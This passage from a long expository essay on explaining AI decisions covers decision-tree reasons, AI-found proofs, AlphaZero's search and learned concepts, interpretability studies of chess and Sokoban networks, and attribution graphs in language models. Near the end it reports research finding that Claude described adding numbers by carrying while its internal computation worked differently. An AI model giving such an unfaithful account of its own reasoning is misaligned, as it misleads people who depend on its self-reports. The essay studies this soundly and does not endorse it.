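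*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a way to detect such conditions. The method removes one condition from the path and compares the rest with every path that leads to the opposite answer. If the remaining conditions still contradict each of those paths, the removed condition was needless. In the example, the only path to "send home" requires normal blood pressure, so "low blood pressure" is enough by itself. Repeating the test until no more conditions can be removed leaves a minimal sufficient reason.

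The redundancy can be large. Suppose a tree checks ten symptoms in turn and admits anyone who has one of them. Its ten paths to "admit" contain 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 conditions, but only ten are needed, one for each path. Reordering the tests doesn't help, because every path after the first still includes the absence of the symptom tested first. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) examines this redundancy in theory and practice, and gives several ways to compute reasons without it.

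Removing them is fast. The simplest method takes time proportional to the square of the tree's size, and a better one takes time proportional to the size. Finding the shortest sufficient reason can be much harder, but a minimal one is usually good enough for a reader. A minimal reason does not replace the path, though, because someone who wants to know why the clinic took every patient's temperature needs the order of the tests.

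### A counterexample in one post

A certificate can be short. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Anthropic's model Fable had found. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces the conjecture to 1884. It concerns functions built from sums and products. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much the function stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function must be reversible, so two different inputs can never give the same output.

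The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three:

```
(1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x (1 + xy)^2 z + 3x y^2 (4 + 3xy)
2x - 3x^2 y - x^3 z
```

The inputs (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both give (0, 2, 0), so the function isn't reversible. A reader can check this in a minute or two. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the determinant is −2 everywhere, so the function meets the conjecture's condition. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional version remains open.

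Anyone who does the arithmetic will be certain of the result, but the arithmetic doesn't show how to find such a function or why one exists. The Pythagorean triples proof was hard to understand only partly because of its length.

### Believing a proof without reading it

Most of the AI-written proofs of 2026 needed a more powerful checker, such as Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. On 24 November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, checked in Lean.

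The conjecture concerns polyhedra, including those with many more than three dimensions. It held that the shortest path along the edges between any two corners is never longer than a polynomial in the number of flat sides and the number of dimensions. This matters for the simplex method, a standard way of finding the cheapest plan within a set of limits, because in theory the method moves from corner to corner along the edges. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture, and reports that experts were already planning a seminar to study the new results.

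The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the disproof at once. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts admits to not having looked at the proof and gives the Lean certificate as the reason for believing it. Huiberts still drew a new conclusion from the result, that the simplex method provably runs faster if the program slightly shifts the limits it works with. Earlier research had shown that the method takes polynomial time with such shifts, and the disproof shows that the traditional method, without them, has no polynomial bound on its running time.

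This argument requires only that the conjecture is false. Somebody has to study the proof to learn why some paths are so long, or whether paths that long could occur in a polyhedron that anyone would use. The smallest example the proof constructs has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

OpenAI had released 372 other results on 6 October. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that some had Lean certificates, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards for many years. Moshkovitz thought the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

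That was a first impression after one evening, but ten days after the release, seven experts on computer-checked proofs still found most of the write-ups impenetrable. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) add in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the papers differ, sometimes significantly, from their Lean versions. In those cases the paper explains a different statement from the one the certificate proves, so a reader who follows the paper may still not know why the certified result is true. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, notes that some papers had no Lean version and might contain mistakes.

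### Errors in a proof that people understood

In October the company Axiom Math used AI agents to check a human-written proof. In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

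Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors this exposed were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that they found a flaw in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) says that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

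Here people had the ideas and the right answer, but part of the argument they relied on did not work. The agents could follow a plan based on the published papers, so much of the understanding came from people, and the machine's role was to provide assurance that the proof was correct.

Avigad and his co-authors had argued ten days earlier that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only for what it offers beyond correctness. They thought Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem probably had little lasting value. Axiom's list of errors partly answers this objection, because it corrects papers that other mathematicians may use, though nobody is likely to learn group theory by reading 43 million lines of Lean.

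### The medallists' declaration

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists feared that companies would produce true-or-false answers too fast for anyone to do this work, and without properly crediting earlier research.

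Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups was already too large for one person to absorb, and interpreting an AI's proof may similarly need many mathematicians.

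The comparison is only partly convincing. Each part of the classification had an author who could answer questions about it, but there may be no human who understands any part of a new AI-written proof. Still, by the medallists' own account of how understanding develops, people could find the ideas later. The dispute is then about whether they can, and whether enough of them will make the effort.

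Some cases are encouraging, and the best documented is 3SUM. In another, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

### From eighteen pages to five

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and researchers had come to assume that no method could lower the exponent. Anthropic's model Claude found one that does. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) give a running time of about n^1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

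In its original proof, Claude reinvented known results, used unnecessary algebra and omitted many citations. Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote and strengthened the proof, and Claude checked the main results in Lean. The central idea is to skip unneeded work when multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Fast methods split the job into a tree of smaller multiplications, so a program that needs only some entries of the result can skip every branch that doesn't affect them. With most methods this saves too little work, but an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 has a structure that saves enough.

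The two had already tried this approach with other identities and failed. That probably helped them explain the proof quickly, because Claude had supplied a missing piece of an idea they knew. They also left out slightly faster but much more complicated versions, the kind of sacrifice Michie had recommended to keep programs within the human window.

Others then simplified the result further. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) note in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* that the first explanation of the main routine took about 18 pages, and that Karingula and Lovett cut this to seven with the help of AI agents. Chan and colleagues' own solution to 3SUM takes about five pages in all and doesn't use matrices.

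Their method starts with the numbers in binary. If two numbers never have a 1 in the same place, adding them involves no carrying, as in 0101 + 1010 = 1111. The sum has a 1 wherever either number does, so a question about adding numbers becomes one about combining sets, for which a simple method exists. Most pairs have a 1 in the same place, so the algorithm repeatedly scrambles the numbers at random, in a way that preserves the sums it is searching for, until a matching pair is likely to have come out without overlap.

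The simpler idea also led to a new theorem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not extend their improvement to sums of more than three numbers. Chan and colleagues extended it to sums of five, seven or any larger odd count of numbers, at least when the inputs are whole numbers and the algorithm is randomised. This is better evidence of understanding than a shorter proof alone, because they used the idea to solve a problem left open by the original proof.

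Chan and colleagues mention another solution to 3SUM, which an AI generated and a user called coldzy17 posted online. It has passed Lean's checks and appears to use the same way of combining sets, but they found no human-written paper explaining its ideas.

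## Search and knowledge in game-playing neural networks, 2016–2026

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Nobody at DeepMind, the London company that built AlphaGo, had written a rule recommending such a move. The program combined search with neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted in training. It produced neither a certificate for the move, as a solver does for its answer, nor a rule that an expert could read, as MYCIN did for its advice.

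### How AlphaZero divides the work

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same algorithm. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search then tests the suggested moves by running many simulations. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network estimates the result from there, and the program uses the estimate to update the average value of every move along the line.

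For each move, the program stores the number of visits (how often it has tried the move), the average value Q and the network's probability P. A simulation always follows the move with the highest score:

```
Q  +  c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)
```

The total counts visits to all the moves in that position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a later paper on AlphaZero, calls the rule PUCT. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has neglected. With c = 1 and 100 total visits, two moves might compare like this:

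| Move | Q | P | Visits | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 81 = 0.574 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.45 + 0.3 × 10 ÷ 21 = 0.593 |

The program tries B next, although A has the better average and the higher probability. If neither average changes, it visits B four times in a row before A has the higher score again. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move with the most visits, which here is A.

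AlphaZero's network started with random weights and learned from games the program played against itself. Training brought the network's estimates of the outcome closer to the game results, and its move probabilities closer to the share of visits each move had received during search. The network therefore learned to predict the results of a search, which gave the next search better move suggestions to start from. Newell had described a trade-off that a designer could make between stored knowledge and search, whereas AlphaZero's training automatically turns search results into stored knowledge.

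After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program with a hand-written scoring formula. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. The programs ran on different hardware, so the match did not isolate the effect of their designs, but AlphaZero was clearly far more selective about which positions it searched. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the move probabilities limit the breadth of the tree and the value estimates limit its depth.

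### What the tree explains

AlphaZero's search tree records which moves the program considered, how often it tried them and which replies it expected. Someone who wants to know why the program didn't play a particular move can follow that branch to the reply that lowered the move's average value. This is a faithful strategic explanation because the program used these same numbers to choose its move.

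The search tree does not explain the values that the network supplied. It may show that move B leads to a position worth 0.2, but not what is wrong with that position. AlphaZero's designers had no list of features to consult, as Deep Blue's designers did.

The probabilities are just as hard to question. Suppose a third move, C, has a probability of 0.01, and the program gives untried moves a Q of 0. C scores only 0.1 after 100 visits to other moves and would need 2,500 to reach 0.5, so the search may end before the program tries it. If C is a brilliant sacrifice, the only record of the mistake is the number 0.01. DENDRAL's planning rules could also exclude the right answer, but a chemist could read them and object.

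### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), concluded from programs like these that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power. In his account, researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

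The chess example is less clear than Sutton suggests, because Deep Blue relied on a handmade scoring formula as well as massive search. Its victory shows that search mattered more than many researchers had hoped, but it does not show that human knowledge was useless.

AlphaZero also depended on knowledge that people had stated, because it needed the exact rules of each game to simulate millions of moves. Nobody can write such exact rules for how an infection develops, so a medical program cannot practise against itself in the same way. People also choose a network's design. Sutton accepts that vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector everywhere in an image. Silver and colleagues note that convolution suits Go better than chess, because the rules of Go are the same all over the board.

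These objections limit the lesson more than they refute it. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts it for problems that are close enough to search and learning and that suit methods based on very large datasets. Sutton's evidence is also a list of successes, so it can't show how often general methods have failed or how long researchers should wait for them to work.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" rejects knowledge that people build into a system, but it doesn't favour search over knowledge in general. AlphaZero examined almost 900 times fewer positions per second than Stockfish, so it relied much more on knowledge, which it had learned. Learned knowledge makes a system's decisions harder to explain. MYCIN could print readable rules only because people had written them, while anyone who wanted AlphaZero's reasons had to look for them in the network.

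### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers can examine what a network represents using a probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. A network processes a position in a series of layers. To find out whether a layer contains information about the "bishop pair" (having both bishops), researchers label many positions, record the layer's activity for each, and train the probe on some of them. If the probe then labels new positions correctly, the layer contains the information in a form the probe can read.

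McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human concepts this way, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. They also tracked these concepts during training. According to a summary in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the concept of the bishop pair was clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

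These results suggest that some human ideas about chess come from the game itself and not just from how people play it. But a probe can find only concepts that somebody has already labelled. Even when it shows that information is present, the network may not use that information to choose a move.

### Teaching grandmasters something new

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts without starting from human labels. They took positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected.

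They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity, meaning a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Weighting the activity and adding it up gives a score, which had to be at least as high along the chosen line as along the rejected ones. (For concepts that a plan avoids, the requirement was reversed.) Among the lists that worked, the method selected one with small weights, most of them zero. For example, suppose a layer has only three numbers:

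| | Activity | Score with weights (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---:|
| Chosen line | (2, 5, 1) | 5 |
| Rejected line | (2, 3, 1) | 3 |

Real layers have thousands of numbers, and many directions that fit a few lines of play are meaningless. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether a weaker player could learn from each concept. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero whose moves matched the final version's on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and then tested it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. A further test removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only concepts that matched patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games.

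Four grandmasters then took part in an experiment. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
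| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked a knight with the bishop, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

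The improvement is encouraging but far from conclusive. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players this strong. The experiment with the student network did include a comparison, and the network learned less from random positions than from examples of the concept. The study also counted the grandmasters' answers as correct only when they matched AlphaZero's. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

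Even after this work, the researchers could not say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. By contrast, when the program CIGOL invented a relation, its user could immediately name it "adjacent". The grandmasters seem to have learned something useful from the examples, though nobody could state it as a rule. A person may therefore be able to grasp an idea without a readable statement of it, but such an idea is much harder to check or pass on.

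A newer method produces explanations in words. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, judge an explanation by whether its idea carries over to new positions. Language models did poorly on this test when they were only told to explain a move. Their method, BinProp, has the models look for properties that appear in the play after one move but not after another, which nearly tripled the models' average score. These explanations may teach a player a lot, but they describe how two lines of play differ, not how the chess program chose one of them.

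### Concepts that fade

Human concepts may be hardest to find in the layers closest to a network's choice of move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without a tree search. They trained probes to recognise six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The most accurate probes were about 80–85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% by layer 15. Guessing between two equally common answers would give 50%.

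Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network becomes less human as it gets closer to a good move. That is possible, but the last layers only have to produce a move, so they may discard information about the centre once earlier layers have used it, or store it in a form that these probes cannot read. The pattern also seems to depend on the concept and the network, since the concept of the bishop pair was clearest in AlphaZero's middle to late layers.

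The paper also tests the probes on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces at the start so that memorised openings are no help. The abstract reports a 10–20% drop in accuracy, but the paper's table shows drops of 1 to 12 percentage points. The network's representation of these concepts seems to depend partly on familiar positions, though less than the abstract suggests.

### A planner that nobody wrote

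Other researchers have looked for search inside networks. The clearest case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a search procedure or a model of what each move would do.

Earlier researchers had used probes to read the network's plans from its activity. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plans directly. The network stores its activity in channels, each with one number for every square of the grid. In one channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will later move right, and other channels do the same for the other directions.

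The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It marks short pieces of path leading away from the boxes and back from the targets.
2. It extends each piece a square at a time, turning mainly when it can't continue straight on.
3. It puts negative numbers at walls and other obstacles. These spread back along the path and erase a route that doesn't work.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

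The network generates possible steps and abandons those that fail, which is close to search as the early researchers understood it. But it keeps no list of what it tried. Later activity overwrites the rejected routes, so an observer has to record them while the network runs.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. They first erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 channels that held paths cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. To account for the difference in group size, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the share by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter much more than the others, even when equal numbers are erased.

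The researchers then edited the path channels to make the network take a different action from the one it had chosen, which worked 88.1% of the time. Edits based on the earlier probes worked 82.5% of the time for moving boxes but only 20.7% for moving the player. The probes had also picked up activity that correlated with the plan but did not control it, so a probe's accurate predictions aren't enough to show how a network works.

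The researchers also cut the connections in the network through which "down" and "right" suppress each other. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, the network then kept both plans active instead of settling on one.

With these results, Taufeeque and colleagues can sometimes give a strategic explanation. The network tends to choose a short route because short routes connect a box to a target sooner, without comparing their lengths. Between two equal routes, it goes down first because the connections for "down" happen to be slightly stronger. Similarly, MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because of the order in which people had entered the rules. The explanation is faithful, but there is no good reason behind the choice. The account is also incomplete, since 21 channels remain unlabeled. However, the main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained the same way.

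### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Chess is harder to examine. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, and its network plays strongly even without the tree search. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs that the network itself looks ahead. They used puzzles with one clearly winning line, made up of the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the three tests Jenner's team ran.

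In one test, Jenner's team made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's answer but hardly affected a weaker network's. They ran Leela's network on both versions, then copied the activity for a single square from the changed version's run into the original's. If this made the winning first move less likely, the activity on that square had mattered. The square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect, although no piece was moving there yet.

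In another test, the team set to zero one of the 4,096 (64 × 64) links that carry information between squares in one part of the network. This link carried information from the destination of the second move back to the destination of the first. Removing it also made the winning move much less likely in some puzzles.

The last test used a probe to predict the second move from the network's activity, which shows only that the information was available. The first two tests are stronger evidence because they changed something inside the network and measured the effect on its choice.

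### When the network overrides its own answer

Jenner's team had studied puzzles that Leela solved, while Sandmann and colleagues looked at its failures. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. Often an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, but the final layer replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", some of which were checkmates in two moves.

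The network was still using look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles, even though it did not play the winning move. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on these puzzles, they found much the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects. In one puzzle, cutting the single link reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, which the network usually rejected in favor of a quiet move. Its late layers also gave more weight to king safety and to reducing the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

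To test this, the researchers shifted the activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but not that it explains all of them. After the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than let it output answers it had already found. Chess puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a network that took more risks would do better on them anyway. Sandmann and colleagues could not say exactly how the network produces its preference for safety.

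Their results show why finding an algorithm in a network does not establish what produced a given move. Look-ahead can make a move more likely without making it the network's choice, because other parts of the network favor other moves. When the network does play the right move, look-ahead may be running, but a simpler heuristic, such as giving check whenever possible, might have produced the same move without it. Sandmann and colleagues cut the link in forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the winning move still ranked first just before the final layer. The winning move lost first place in only 29.9% of them. In the others, different links or simpler heuristics were enough to keep it there.

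### Tracing a single decision

Explaining a particular move therefore requires tests on that move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* for a position in which White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. A newer Leela network, again without its tree search, gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a different capture with a pawn.

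Lin and colleagues broke the network's activity down into features that each respond to something specific on the board. One detects White's pawns, and another marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When they made the network represent the captured pawn as defended by the rook, the probability of checkmate fell to 9.3%. The original probability had therefore depended partly on the rook not defending the pawn.

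They traced the hesitation to an unlikely source, a white pawn in front of White's own king:

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature switched off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Queen gives checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn captures | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen captures another piece | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The pawn is irrelevant to the checkmate, but Lin and colleagues argue that detecting it made the network give too much weight to defence. Sandmann and colleagues had found excessive caution in a different Leela network using a different method, which makes this explanation more plausible. But the detailed account covers only one position, and some feature labels are less reliable than others. The pawn feature matched its description every time, while some features for complicated tactics matched theirs only 65–75% of the time.

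This comes closer than the tree does to explaining where a probability came from. It is also a lot of work for one move, and the full program would probably never have made the mistake. Once the tree search tried the queen move, the game would end and the move's value would rise to +1. The tree would then conclusively justify the move without showing why the network had given it a low probability.

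## Search and knowledge in language models, 2020–2026

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion weights that continues the text it is given. Training on a large collection of text adjusted the weights to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To predict well, a network has to learn many facts. It can continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but it has no knowledge base where a person could read, correct or delete that fact.

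### Facts without a knowledge base

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. Many researchers suspected that the MLPs stored the model's factual knowledge.

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores facts. They scrambled the model's activity for the subject of a sentence, then restored one piece at a time to see which pieces brought back the right answer. MLPs in the middle layers seemed to matter most. By changing the weights in one of these layers, the group could make the model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

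In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues showed that the layer where this test located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit. An edit can override an answer without changing whatever originally produced it, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

### Tracing a two-step question

More recent work looks at how pieces of information combine to produce a particular word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method developed at Anthropic for drawing an "attribution graph" of a model's response to one prompt:

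1. Train a second network to imitate the MLPs. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the imitation uses many more units, with only a few active at once. These units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record which features are active. Add "error nodes" for whatever the imitation gets wrong, and hold the attention patterns fixed.
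3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.
4. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and four-fifths of the behaviour that the full graph explained.
5. Group similar features by hand and name the groups.
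6. Change those features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it wrote "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers then intervened in the model itself:

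| Change to the model's activity | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model writes something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model writes "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most convincing, because swapping the "Texas" features for the California features would be unlikely to produce California's capital if the "Texas" features represented something else. The name alone is weak evidence, since researchers chose it and McDermott had warned how easily such names mislead.

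The model therefore took an intermediate step that nobody had written and that did not appear in its output. However, the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Both routes contributed to the answer, so "it worked out the state and then looked up the capital" is an accurate but incomplete explanation.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those. Even after step 4, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The short accounts in the paper simplify these graphs, which already simplify the model.

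Holding attention fixed can leave the most important part of a computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered three years, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised that 1945 was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

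The graphs also show only active features by default, but a model may give an answer because something has suppressed the alternative. MYCIN's record included the rules that failed, whereas a researcher studying a language model has to guess which of millions of inactive features might have mattered.

The imitation could also reach the same output by a different process. One layer after an intervention, it responded much as the original model did, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model, and the experiments in step 6 are the main evidence for it.

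By 2026 other researchers were automating the slow work of grouping and naming features. *ADAG* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, including on the Dallas question. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a test on 100 similar questions, half about US states and half about countries. The automated method found the intermediate step in 97. In two of the other three, people found features for that step that the method had missed, and in the third the graph contained none. This suggests the Dallas result was not a lucky example, though all 100 questions have the same simple form.

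Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, used the graphs to revisit the Eiffel Tower edit. They changed the weights of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, so that it placed the tower in Rome, and compared its graphs before and after. They also made 500 other edits. On average, about 96% of the features in the edited model's graph were more active than before. Most of the changes were no larger than those on prompts about unedited facts, and excluding these left 14%. The changed features included some for the old and new answers and some for the history and geography surrounding them. Making the same edit in McCarthy's Advice Taker would have meant replacing one sentence.

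The edits also made the imitation used to study them less accurate. Friedman and Song had not trained a new one for each edited model, and the existing one represented the edited facts much less well than other facts.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59 along two parallel paths, rather than one column at a time as taught in school. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together these gave 95.

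The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that did not look like arithmetic. In one, the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about other models. They found many neurons that each responded to a numerical pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and that together produced the right answer. They called this a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is simple enough to describe, but there are many, and no single one explains how the model adds.

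When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method people teach, and it gives a reader both the idea and the proof. But the graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before, with no sign of carrying, so the explanation is unfaithful.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add by adjusting its weights until its sums were right, and that it learned to explain addition in a different part of training, by imitating explanations that people had written. Wick and Thompson's program Rex also constructed its explanations separately from its reasoning, but they had designed it to do so.

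Models may have better access to some of their other processes. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model can report and reason with a limited set of its internal representations, but not with most of its processing. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they identified these representations by measuring the average effect of network activity on later output across many contexts. If they are right, a model's account of its own reasoning could be accurate for some steps and invented for others.

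### Planned rhymes and improvised rhymes

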